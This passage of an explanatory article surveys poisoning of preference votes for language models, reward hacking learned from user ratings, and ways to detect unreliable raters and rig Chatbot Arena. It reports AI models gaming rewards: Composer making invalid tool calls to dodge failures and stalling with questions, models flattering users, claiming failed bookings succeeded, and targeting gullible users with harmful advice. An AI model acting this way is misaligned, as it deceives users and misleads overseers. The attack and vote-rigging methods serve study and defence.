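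Much of the disagreement may come from the topic of the clean data. Thousands of honest votes on recipes and homework do little to counteract 200 false votes about wags, because none of the honest votes concern wags. Hilel and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their result. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, too, the extra clean examples were harmless instructions, unrelated to the harmful requests in the attack.

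Honest votes on the same question do oppose the false ones, as in the earlier example about medicines, so an attacker's share of the votes on the subject they target may matter much more than their share of all votes.

Adding clean data can make an attack stronger. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers. A copy of the model, instructed to answer in German, had written each list for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and the model trained on them alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

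Their explanation is that "Michael" and the task of listing numbers always appear together in the poisoned data, so training can't tell which of them goes with German. The clean lists show that the task alone doesn't. In a simple regression model, they write the strength of the planted behaviour as:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q · n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for closely matching data. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists changes to the model. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 matching clean lists raises L to 0.76, while any amount of unrelated data leaves it at 0.03. With only 100 poisoned lists, L stays at about 0.06 even with all 100,000 matching clean lists, so the attacker still needs a minimum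 number of poisoned lists.

This effect wouldn't help someone who wants to mislead everybody, because it ties the behaviour to a trigger that most people never type. It might protect ordinary users from a rating attack. If honest people also vote on normal questions about the same subject, the model may learn to give the false answer only to the attacker's artificial prompts. Clarke and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning and an image classifier, so nobody yet knows whether this happens with votes.

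The share of corrupted data clearly matters for general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining data at random and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The damage grew approximately as C · ε^a, where ε is the corrupted share and C and a are fitted constants. The measured exponent a wasn't a whole number and changed with model size and training time. Smooth mathematical models predict an exponent of 2, in which case halving the corrupted share would cut the damage to a quarter.

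These were pretraining experiments, but careless ratings should behave in a similar way because they too are spread over every subject.

### How this might work in a deployed assistant

Hilel and colleagues report results mainly for one small model, although they also checked them on Qwen 2.5-7B. *PoisonBench* suggests that an attack's effect can depend heavily on the model and the subject. In its tests, the same attack on one Mistral model raised mentions of Tesla by 4 percentage points and mentions of Starbucks by 86. Results for wags and a few headlines are therefore weak evidence of how easily an attacker could plant a particular claim in a much larger assistant.

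A company may block part of the attack by using votes to train a separate reward model. KTO trains the assistant directly on the answers that users rated, whereas a reward model scores new answers from the assistant. The reward model might give a high score to an answer that calls a wag an animal, but this would have no effect if the assistant never gave that answer to an ordinary question. This would protect against new facts better than against bad habits such as insecure code, which an assistant already produces occasionally. *Best-of-Venom* is consistent with this reasoning, since its attack weakened when only the reward model, and not the language model, was trained on the poisoned answers. Hilel and colleagues didn't test their attack on a separate reward model.

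The votes also have to reach the training data. If a company trains on a random 1% of its votes, an attacker who casts 200 can expect only two of them to be used. Even if the number of poisoned votes matters more than their share of the data, only those left after sampling and filtering count, and a limit on each user's votes would reduce them further. A filter might also catch the attacker's prompts because they are unusual and repetitive, though an attacker could vary the wording. Hilel and colleagues found that a mixture of several wordings worked about as well as a single one.

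The researchers couldn't evaluate the filters that companies use, and an outside attacker would have the same difficulty. If the next model gave the right answer, the attacker couldn't tell whether a filter had removed the votes or the company had never trained on them. The researchers told major providers about the attack so that the companies could work on defences.

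## Models that learn to exploit the people who rate them

A model can also learn bad habits from ratings when nobody is attacking it. If people tend to rate some bad answers highly, such as flattering ones, preference tuning makes those answers more common. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns high reward by exploiting flaws in the reward signal instead of doing the task well. The best-known example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong.

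### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

Suppose some users wrongly believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia and ask an assistant to confirm it. Before preference tuning, the assistant agrees 20% of the time and corrects them 80% of the time. Suppose also that 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer when they see both. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the agreeing answer's reward is then higher by the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41. Full tuning changes the odds of agreeing as follows, where β is again the strength of the drift penalty:

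odds after tuning = odds before tuning × e^(reward gap / β)

| Strength of the penalty, β | How often the tuned assistant agrees |
|---|---|
| 1 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 36% |
| 0.25 | 56% |
| 0.1 | 94% |

With the weakest penalty, a 60% majority among raters produces an assistant that agrees 94% of the time. More votes in the same proportions wouldn't change this.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result. If the model shows some behaviour with probability p before tuning, tuning changes that probability by:

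p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of e^(reward/β) over answers that show the behaviour, m₀ is the same average over answers that don't, and Z is the average over all answers. In the Sydney example with β = 0.5, m₁ is 2.25, m₀ is 1 and Z is 1.25. The formula then gives a rise of 16 percentage points, from 20% to 36%.

Because of the factor p · (1 − p), an assistant that almost never agrees with the mistake at first is safer. If it agrees 1% of the time before training, it agrees only about 2% of the time after training with β = 0.5. But with β = 0.1 the rate rises to 37%, so hard enough training can make even a rare bad answer common.

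Even if raters usually prefer agreement, their ratings may not make the model more sycophantic. Suppose the assistant can give one answer that agrees with the user or any of ten equally likely corrections. Raters prefer the agreeing answer to nine of the corrections 60% of the time, but they prefer the tenth, which is especially clear, to the agreeing answer 99% of the time. The corrections then have a higher average reward than the agreeing answer, so tuning makes the assistant correct people more often.

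Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. On those prompts, a model agreed more often when it chose the highest-scoring answer from a larger set. On the other prompts, it agreed less often. Training on these reward models would therefore make a model worse on a large minority of questions, even though they scored corrections higher on most.

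Rating buttons may strengthen this bias toward agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that raters favor agreement most often when they wrote the prompt themselves, because a rater who shares the prompt's mistake will see a correction as wrong. Paid workers usually rate answers to other people's prompts, while users of an assistant rate answers to their own.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

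OpenAI began releasing its update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

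OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer and more cautious account on 2 May, it wrote that the update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined.

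OpenAI believes that the changes, including the extra reward based on thumbs votes, together weakened the primary reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company writes that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers, and that this "likely" amplified the shift. It doesn't say how much the votes contributed, or report a test that removed only the votes. OpenAI also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

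Adding a thumbs signal can weaken or reverse the primary signal's penalty for flattery. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer at −1 and the thumbs signal scores it at +0.5. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the total is −0.85, and training makes flattery rarer. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the total is −0.4, so flattery is still penalized, but less. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the total is +0.05, and training makes flattery more common. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights.

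OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Its standard tests of the model's behaviour looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The A/B tests also looked good, but they counted thumbs votes among other things, so a model that had learned to win thumbs-ups would do well in them. OpenAI later called its decision to trust these results over its expert testers' doubts "the wrong call" and promised to let such doubts block a release.

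OpenAI said its testers were more worried about tone and style and hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. According to The Decoder's summary of New York Times reporting, the team responsible for the model's tone had found the new version too sycophantic, but it won the A/B tests because users came back more often. The newspaper had interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. If this is right, implicit feedback from users' return visits also helped the overly sycophantic version win.

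The thumbs signal can't explain all of ChatGPT's sycophancy. The newspaper's article, republished in The Star as *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), describes emails that OpenAI's leaders received in March, before the update, from users who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The version that OpenAI restored in April also had problems with sycophancy, according to The Decoder.

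### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Meta ran a cleaner test on its chatbot, Meta AI, whose users can react to a message with a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which messages would receive a heart. They then tuned three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, varying only the weight given to predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users. The table compares the two versions tuned to earn hearts with the one that wasn't.

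| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users gave hearts to only about one message in a thousand, so a 28% rise means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The helpfulness scores came from a separate reward model trained on expert judgments.

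The change was mostly a more cheerful tone. But people often use a heart to end a conversation, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Both versions tuned for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the higher weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and when one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly.

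Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with how often users actually gave hearts. But the model seemed poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals, because people rarely give a heart to a refusal. Han and colleagues tried filtering such cases out of the training data, with little success. A company can therefore train a worse assistant even if it predicts its users' ratings accurately.

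### Avoiding bad ratings at Cursor

Implicit feedback can cause reward hacking too, as it did in Composer, the programming model in the code editor Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from people's sessions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards and uses them to adjust the model. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

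Cursor measured modest gains in A/B tests of Composer 1.5. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and delays fell by 10.3%. But Composer also learned two ways to avoid a bad reward.

One exploit involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor at first discarded any example that contained an invalid call, and Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail. Suppose a success earns +1 and a failure −1, and Composer has a 30% chance of completing a task. Its expected reward for trying is −0.4, while an invalid call earns 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples.

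In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on its edits, so it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. An assistant should ask when a request is ambiguous, but this reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking and write the code. Composer edited code less and less often until Cursor noticed the decline and changed the reward.

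Both problems came from the rules Cursor used to turn people's behaviour into rewards, and neither required a careless or dishonest user. Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking can't go unnoticed for long in a real product, because people who need working code will complain, and each hack then helps the company find a fault in its training. This is plausible for programming, where a user soon notices that the code hasn't changed, but less convincing for flattery, since the people who tried the new GPT-4o in A/B tests liked it. The short cycle lets Cursor correct a bad reward within hours, but by then it may already have released several models trained on it.

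### Singling out the users who can be misled

GPT-4o's flattery was so widespread that people noticed it within days. A model that misled only a few users would be harder to catch. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on ratings could produce such a model. They used simulated users, partly because giving real people harmful advice would have been unethical.

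The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. Other language models simulated the users and scored its answers from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs, and tuned the model on them with KTO. They then collected new conversations with the tuned model and repeated the process. They ran this experiment in four settings.

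| Setting | What simulated users rated highly | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about a personal problem, such as drinking | Support for a harmful wish | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that failed | Not hearing about the error | Claim success, or discourage the booking |
| Asking whether to try something risky | Advice that led them to try it, since the simulation made it pleasant | Leave out the dangers |
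| Asking about politics | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters.

In the first setting, Williams and colleagues also tested a mix of users, with short profiles describing some as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the rest as independent. Only the gullible users rewarded encouragement. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers tested the 2% figure only in this setting, so such a small group may not be enough in the other three.

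A model can learn to exploit gullible users even if they are a small share of the people rating it. Suppose 2% of users are gullible and give +1 for encouragement and −1 for honest advice, while everyone else does the reverse. Encouraging everybody earns an average rating of −0.96, and giving everybody honest advice earns 0.96. A model that can tell the two groups apart earns 1 by encouraging only the gullible users and giving everyone else honest advice. The gain from 0.96 to 1 is small, but training still pushes the model towards treating the groups differently.

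The model could learn to target vulnerable users even when their profiles didn't mention gullibility. In another version, with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the profiles differed only in that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to use the colour. When the profiles were identical, it could still learn something from how people replied. It then gave harmful answers to 75% of vulnerable users and, by mistake, to 20% of the others.

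Standard tests mostly missed the problem. Scores for sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed after training, and when 2% of users were gullible, they didn't differ from the original model's. The test questions didn't resemble the conversations in which the model had learned to cause harm.

Williams and colleagues then tried using another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to veto harmful conversations before they were used for training. Because the judge was a model, the results don't show how well human annotators would do. They tried several versions, including one that scored harm on a five-point scale and one that used the vetoed conversations as bad examples. The vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every case.

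In the booking setting, vetoes stopped the model from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded. It learned instead to talk people out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the trip, and the judge often let this through. In the personal-problems and politics settings, the judge caught much of the harmful behaviour, but the model could still learn it from borderline conversations that passed. Adding ordinary safety examples didn't help much with personal problems either, even when they made up 75% of the training data. The added examples did improve scores on standard tests, which could make a company think it had solved the problem.

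These results show that such training can produce a model that targets vulnerable people, but not how often this happens in real products. The simulated users rated far more consistently than people do, and the booking tool failed unrealistically often.

### What Claude's users rate highly

Ratings from a real assistant suggest that users sometimes approve of answers that could harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, sampled more than 500,000 conversations that Claude's users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.5 to look for three kinds of risk: the assistant might give the user false beliefs, make moral judgments on the user's behalf, or take over personal decisions, for instance by writing every message to a partner. They call this potential for disempowerment, because the user may end up with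 beliefs, judgments or actions that don't fit reality or their own values.

Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-ups than the average rated conversation. The pattern was similar across subjects, so it can't be explained simply by people who discuss relationships rating more generously than people who discuss software.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. When users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, their ratings were still above average. When they had acted against their own values or accepted a judgment that didn't fit them, their ratings were well below average, often because they already regretted it. People can mark an answer down for misleading them only if they know it did, and someone who has just come to believe a conspiracy theory usually doesn't know they were misled.

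This is weaker evidence than an experiment would give. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so a user might have liked some other part of it. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. Only some users rate conversations, and they may differ from the rest. The classifier made mistakes, although over 95% of its labels were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. Severe risk of false beliefs, the most common severe type, appeared in only 0.076% of the researchers' separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations.

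A reward model trained on more than thumbs votes may not share this bias, but it may not discourage disempowering answers either. Sharma, McCain and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited such answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 respond to each one 32 times. They then selected responses with a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. Selecting for higher reward did not change the share of disempowering answers much.

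### Why the same weakness helps attackers

None of these cases is data poisoning in the strict sense. The people who liked GPT-4o's flattery probably had no plan to change the model, and many of their votes must have been sincere. A company can delete a poisoner's votes once it finds them, but it would have to delete honest votes from ordinary users to remove the preference for flattery. The next users would then vote the same way.

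But training uses only the votes, not the reasons for them, so a campaign can have the same effect as a bias among honest raters. In the Sydney example, agreement would also get 60% of the votes if honest raters split evenly and a campaign cast a fifth of all votes, every one for agreement.

An attacker can also amplify a bias that users already have. If honest raters favour agreement by 60% to 40% and the same campaign adds its votes, agreement gets 68% of the total. With β = 0.5, the tuned assistant then agrees 53% of the time, compared with 36% without the campaign.

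The model that singled out gullible users had in effect acquired a backdoor triggered by the user's profile, though nobody had planted it. Williams and colleagues point out that users might create one on purpose by rating harmful answers highly in an assistant that remembers who they are. Such a backdoor would affect only people with similar profiles, so the company would be unlikely to find it by testing the assistant with an empty memory.

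## Detecting unreliable raters

If a company can't find a planted habit by testing the finished model, it can look for the cause in the ratings. It can learn almost nothing about a rater from a single vote, so most methods compare several votes from the same person with each other, with other people's votes, or with answers the company already knows.

### Checks on one rater at a time

The most direct check is a question with a known answer. Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta hid one conversation with a known answer among those they gave crowdworkers to judge, and threw out all the work of anyone who misjudged it (*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, 2022). When a check has only two possible answers, a random clicker passes half the time. Requiring five correct answers in a row lets through only about 3% of random clickers, but it also rejects about 23% of careful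 raters if they get each check right 95% of the time.

Paid workers expect to be tested with answers whose quality is already known, but users of an assistant don't. To test a user, the company would have to show a deliberately bad answer to someone who wanted help. Strategic raters would also pass, because someone who rates answers to promote the egg cookers they sell has no reason to lie about the capital of France.

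The company can also show a rater the same pair of answers twice, some time apart and with the sides swapped. Nobody needs to know which answer is better. If a rater is right with probability r and makes errors independently, they choose the same answer both times with probability r² + (1 − r)². That is 82% for someone who is right 90% of the time and 50% for someone who clicks at random. Someone who always picks the left-hand answer contradicts themselves every time. But honest raters also change their minds about close pairs, and a strategic rater can give the same false rating both times.

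Response time is easy to collect because the user doesn't have to do anything extra. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the public comparison site now called Arena. For the paper, graduate students judged a sample of the site's comparisons again, checking facts with a search engine and taking three to five minutes per comparison on average. A user who votes after two seconds can't have checked facts this way, but may still be right, for instance if one answer is in the wrong language. A slow vote isn't necessarily careful either, because the user may have stepped away or a program may have been set to wait. A fast vote is therefore a reason to look at the user's other votes, but weak grounds for deleting that vote.

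Side bias is the simplest sign to test for. If the company shows the answers in random order, a rater who reads both should pick the left one about half the time. The probability that such a rater picks the left one ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024, but among a million careful users with ten votes each, almost a thousand would do so by chance, so the company needs longer runs of votes before it judges a rater unreliable.

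It can also correct the totals without identifying anyone. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began turning 10% of its ordinary chat sessions into comparisons in March 2026, and found that these votes favoured the left-hand answer. It corrected for this by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry model, which in simplified form becomes:

P(left preferred to right) = σ(r(left) − r(right) + b)

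If b, the advantage of being on the left, were 0.2, the left-hand answer would get 55% of the votes between two equally good models. Estimating b from all the votes keeps this advantage out of the models' scores. Arena doesn't give a cause for the advantage, but hurried clicking may be responsible, since these comparisons interrupt a chat much as ChatGPT's do.

### Estimating reliability without knowing the answers

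When several people rate the same answers, a company can estimate how reliable each person is from how often they agree. The standard method comes from the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene, who published it in 1979 and applied it to doctors' assessments of patients. It estimates the true labels and the raters' reliability together:

1. Start with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote on each answer.
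2. Estimate how often each rater matches those labels.
3. Work out the probability of each label again, giving more weight to the more reliable raters.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Weighting votes by each rater's accuracy can overturn a majority. Suppose a rater who is right 90% of the time says an answer is good, and two others, who are right 60% and 50% of the time, say it is bad. If the answer is good, the probability of these three votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.18. If it is bad, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.03. If good and bad were equally likely before the votes, the chance that the answer is good is now 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.03), or 86%.

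In effect, the method gives each vote a weight of log(r / (1 − r)), where r is the rater's reliability, the probability that they are right. Raters with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 have weights of 2.2, 0.4 and 0, so the one who clicks at random has no influence. Someone who is right only 10% of the time would have a weight of −2.2, so the method would count their "bad" as strong evidence for "good".

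It may seem circular to judge raters by labels that come from the same raters, but the pattern of agreement contains real information. Suppose raters A, B and C each judge thousands of answers, half of them good. A and B agree 74% of the time, A and C 58%, and B and C 56%. If their errors are independent and equally common on good and bad answers, then for any two raters:

2 × (rate of agreement) − 1 = (2r₁ − 1) · (2r₂ − 1)

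The left-hand side is 0.48 for A and B, 0.16 for A and C, and 0.12 for B and C. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2r − 1)² = 0.64 for rater A, so A is right 90% of the time. The same calculation, which doesn't require knowing any correct answers, gives 80% for B and 60% for C.

The square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8, which would make A right 10% of the time. Hosseini and colleagues ran into this ambiguity, and the usual way to resolve it is again to assume that most raters are honest. The method also depends on raters making errors independently. If twenty people agree to give the same false ratings, they match one another perfectly, and the method may score them as the most reliable raters.

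The full method gives each rater separate error rates for good and bad answers, which is important for thumbs votes. If 80% of an assistant's answers are good, a user who always presses thumbs-up is right 80% of the time and looks fairly reliable. Separate rates show that this user approves of every bad answer as well as every good one, so their thumbs-up carries no information about quality.

Dawid and Skene's method needs several people to rate the same answer, which is easy to arrange with a paid panel. But most of an assistant's answers appear in one person's private chat, and nobody else rates them.

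### Comparing raters with a model

A model trained on everybody's ratings can substitute for the missing raters by predicting how an answer should be rated. The company then checks how often each user disagrees with the predictions. Ju and colleagues tested this with a benchmark called SafetyMix. They took messages that crowdworkers had labelled safe or unsafe, gave about ten to each simulated user, and altered some users' labels. In each test, half the users were honest and half were one kind of "troll".

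| Type of troll | Messages they submit | How they label them |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary | Flip 80% of labels |
| Master | Hard to classify | Flip 80% of labels |
| Lazy | Ordinary | Label 80% at random |
| Safe | Ordinary and hard | Mark everything safe |
| Unsafe | Ordinary and hard | Mark everything unsafe |
| Gaslight | Only subtly unsafe | Mark everything safe |

"Troll" is a harsh name for some of these users. The lazy type is a careless rater, and the safe type acts like someone who presses thumbs-up every time.

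The researchers used 200 labelled messages to train a classifier to recognise unsafe messages, and compared several ways of cleaning the labels first. Per-example methods, which check each label separately, split the data into parts, train a model on all but one part, and use it to predict the labels in the remaining part. If the prediction differs from the user's label, they remove the message or flip its label. Soft bootstrapping, a gentler version, keeps every message but trains the classifier towards a mixture of the user's label and the classifier's own prediction.

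Per-user removal instead drops everything from a user who disagrees with the predictions too often. A combined filter drops the worst users and then removes suspicious labels from the rest. The last method gives each label a soft score:

score = α · f + (1 − α) · g

Here f is the probability that the model gives to the user's label, g is the average of f over the same user's other labels, and α sets the balance between them. Suppose α is 0.5 and f is 0.6 for a label. The score is then 0.75 if the user's other labels average 0.9, but 0.4 if they average 0.2. With a cut-off of 0.5, the filter keeps the label from the first user and removes the same label from the second.

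The table shows how often the final classifier was wrong on correctly labelled test messages, with safe and unsafe messages counting equally.

| Filter | All honest | Standard | Master | Lazy | Safe | Unsafe | Gaslight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 29% | 16% | 21% | 22% | 21% |
| Per-example flipping | 6% | 23% | 20% | 11% | 18% | 17% | 29% |
| Per-example removal | 5% | 19% | 18% | 8% | 20% | 21% | 31% |
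| Soft bootstrapping | 4% | 24% | 28% | 19% | 16% | 19% | 21% |
| Per-user removal | 6% | 23% | 23% | 13% | 20% | 21% | 38% |
| Combined removal | 5% | 12% | 11% | 8% | 10% | 10% | 28% |
| Soft per-user score | 4% | 15% | 14% | 9% | 17% | 21% | 30% |
| Perfect removal | 4% | 8% | 5% | 6% | 6% | 5% | 5% |

With standard trolls, about 40% of all labels were wrong. Per-example removal cut the error from 31% to 19%. Combined removal cut it to 12%, close to the 8% from perfect removal, so a user's other labels do help. But removing whole users did worse than judging labels one by one, because even a standard troll gives some correct labels.

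The combined filter also removed a lot of good data. With standard trolls, it caught 83% of the examples it was meant to remove, but these made up only 54% of what it deleted. When every user was honest, most of the filters raised the error slightly, from 4% to 5% or 6%.

Against gaslight trolls, who submit only subtly unsafe messages and mark them safe, soft bootstrapping did only as well as no filter, and every other filter did worse. Ju and colleagues suggest this was partly because the data contained no correctly labelled messages of this kind, so the model couldn't learn from honest users that a subtle insult is unsafe. Per-example removal found only 12% of the gaslight trolls' labels, and most of what it deleted came from honest users. Per-user removal deleted only gaslight trolls' labels and caught 63% of them, yet it had the highest error of all, which is harder to explain.

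The attack involving wags, an imaginary animal, could exploit the same weakness, because a model trained on honest users' ratings has little basis for rejecting a thumbs-up on a false answer about the animal.

SafetyMix used simulated trolls and very little data. The researchers also tried the soft score on 527 messages that real people sent to BlenderBot 3, where it detected poor messages better than a per-example filter. That test measured how well the score detected poor messages rather than false ratings, although Xu and colleagues later reported that filtering helped when they trained the chatbot's successor, BlenderBot 3x.

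### How many ratings it takes to judge someone

A company needs a long record of votes to tell a careless user from an honest one, because even an honest user will sometimes disagree with a reference such as expert judgments. When Chiang and colleagues compared Arena's votes with those of two experts, the public agreed with an expert between 73% and 83% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79% or 90% of the time, depending on the models compared.

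Suppose an honest user matches the reference 75% of the time and a random clicker 50%. The company wants to wrongly accuse no more than 5% of honest users and miss no more than 5% of random clickers. The number of ratings it needs from each user is approximately:

n = (1.645 · (√(0.5 · 0.5) + √(0.75 · 0.25)) / (0.75 − 0.5))² ≈ 38

The two square roots measure how much chance affects each kind of user's results, and 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% in one tail of a normal distribution. The company needs about 11 ratings on easy questions, which honest users get right 90% of the time. It needs about 224 to tell an honest user from one who lies occasionally and matches the reference 65% of the time.

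Most users never give that many ratings. By January 2024, Chatbot Arena had 243,329 votes from 90,051 users, an average of about 2.7 each, even though these users had come to a site for comparing models.

Even 38 ratings from each user wouldn't be enough to justify deleting every flagged user's votes. If 50 in 1,000 users click at random, the test would catch about 48 of them but also flag about 48 of the 950 honest users, so about half of the flagged users would be honest. The company could instead lower the weight of flagged users' votes, which some training methods do automatically.

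A company that runs an assistant can make up for short voting records by looking for links between accounts. Twenty accounts with two votes each are impossible to judge separately, but if one person owns them all, the company has 40 votes to examine. Accounts may share an internet address or a payment card, open within minutes of each other, or send the same unusual prompts. None of these is proof, since everyone in a university library may share an address, and many people copy prompts from the same website. Attackers can also change addresses. But the company usually has better information than a public voting site, because its users sign in and some of them pay.

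### Chatbot Arena as a public test

Arena offers the best public evidence on how these methods perform, because it has published many of its votes and researchers have repeatedly looked for ways to manipulate it. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn the votes into a ranking. The votes can also become training data. In October 2026 Arena announced a method for tuning image generators that it had trained on 5 million of its users' votes.

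Its published test for odd users compares each vote with earlier votes on the same two models:

p = (1 + number of earlier votes at least as favourable to the second model) / (1 + number of earlier votes)

Suppose 9 of 100 earlier voters preferred the second model and a new user does too. Then p is 10/101, or about 0.1. The test adds up −2 · log(p) over the user's votes, so this vote adds about 4.6. Ten such votes total about 46, well above the limit of about 35 for ten votes, and the site flags the user. If the user instead splits the ten votes evenly between the two models, the total is 23 and the user passes. A vote for the first model always gives p = 1 and adds nothing, so the published formula can flag users only for surprising votes for the second model.

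Chiang and colleagues tried the method on 25 users whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless, such as "hi" sent 100 times, and 25 normal users with at least 50 votes each. It flagged 13 of the 25 odd users and one normal user. The 12 it missed behaved oddly only some of the time. *SciArena* (2025) describes another public site that uses the same method for votes on answers to scientific questions.

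By 2024 Chatbot Arena used the bot detectors Cloudflare and reCAPTCHA, limited daily votes from each IP address and removed duplicates of the most common prompts. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, got past both bot detectors with a program that sent 100 prompts and cast only "tie" votes, to avoid distorting the ranking.

Zhao and colleagues estimated the effect of bad votes by altering a public file of 55,000 Arena votes. When they made 10% of the votes random, one of three test models rose from 39th to 34th place, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed at 21st. Random votes don't favour any model, but many models in the middle of the ranking have almost equal scores, so small chance differences can reorder them. When 10% of the votes were hostile and always favoured the test model, the model in 21st place rose to 17th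 and the one in 36th rose to 29th. They acknowledge that nobody knows what share of Arena's real votes are random.

#### Rigging the ranking

To promote a particular model, an attacker first has to recognise its answers. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the words in answers from 22 models. With well-chosen prompts, the classifiers recognised most target models more than 95% of the time.

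In simulations with 1.7 million past votes, an attacker needed 3,127 votes to move the fifth-ranked model to first place, but only 381 to move a model near the bottom up four places. Because the site chooses which models appear, the attacker had to send about 206,000 prompts to get 3,127 chances to vote for the fifth-ranked model. A user who sends 66 prompts for every vote is conspicuous unless they spread the work over many accounts.

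An attacker can avoid this pattern by voting on every pair, since a false vote against a close rival also helps the target. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested a filter that discards a vote if the losing model had more than a 70% chance of winning, based on past results. Attackers who voted on every pair still raised their target by more than six places, perhaps because many of their useful votes were on more evenly matched pairs.

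Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, found that an attacker who votes for the target model when it appears, and otherwise for the weaker model, does almost as well as one who calculates the best vote each time. In a dataset of about 100,000 votes, fewer than 2,000 from the attacker were often enough to raise the target two or three places, and up to 10,000 raised some models by 15 places. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, so 2,000 votes here would correspond to about 100,000 on Arena's main text ranking, which has more than 5 million.

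An attacker can rig the ranking without casting a false vote. Fleisig and colleagues raised one model from 33rd to 18th place by adding copies of real votes on comparisons in Hungarian, a language in which the model did well. Checking raters' honesty would not detect this, so the site has to look at the prompts instead, for example by giving each language a fixed weight in the ranking.

#### Making an attack expensive

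Huang and colleagues, who worked with Arena's developers, don't expect any defence to stop a rich attacker, who could simply hire people to vote. They measure defences by how much they add to the cost of an attack:

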